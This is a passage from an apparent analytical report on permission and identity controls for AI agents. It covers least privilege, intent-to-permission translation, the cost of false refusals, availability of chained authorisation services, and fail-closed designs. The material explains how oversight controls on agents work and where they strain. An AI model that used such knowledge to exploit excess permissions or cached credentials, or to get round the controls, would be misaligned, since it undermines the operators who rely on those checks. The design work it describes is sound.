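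South points out that giving a flexible agent permissions in advance conflicts with least privilege. Granting everything the agent might need leaves excess permissions that an attacker can use, while granting only what it needs right now means somebody has to approve each addition. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of calls in a few seconds, and an analyst who has to approve each one will soon stop reading the requests.

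South suggests approving the overall intention and having software translate it into narrow permissions. Kasselman and colleagues also leave the format of the resulting policy out of their draft, so each company has to work out both the translation and the format. A company with 20 agents that each perform 15 kinds of task needs 300 sets of permissions. At half an hour to write and review each set, that is 150 hours of work before any tool changes.

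Rules that are too narrow block legitimate work. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, at 91% without ATI and 92% with it. But ATI refuses every write to another organisation's records, so the test tasks evidently didn't depend on such writes. A company that places orders with its suppliers would need exceptions to that rule. The loss of legitimate work was much greater in the FIDES tests, whose banking tasks often conflicted with the policy.

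Even a low refusal rate can create a lot of work. If agents make 1,000 legitimate calls a day and the policy wrongly refuses 2% of them, employees have 20 refusals to deal with. At ten minutes each, that takes more than three hours a day, and the easiest way to reduce the work is to widen the agents' permissions.

The company must also keep the identity system running, and *Delegation Without Trust* considers this a larger burden than the delay the system adds. If every call needs the login server, a policy engine and a broker, each is available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, then all three are working 99.7% of the time. That means about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with about nine for one component. Cached certificates and tokens can keep agents working through a short failure, but they also delay the effect of a revocation.

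Sharma's design halts an agent if it can't confirm its policy is current. That is sensible for a drug dose, but it would be excessive to apply to every call at Ana's company. During an outage, the invoice agent could reasonably keep reading invoices for a few minutes on a cached decision, while any change to a supplier's payout account waits until the checks work again.
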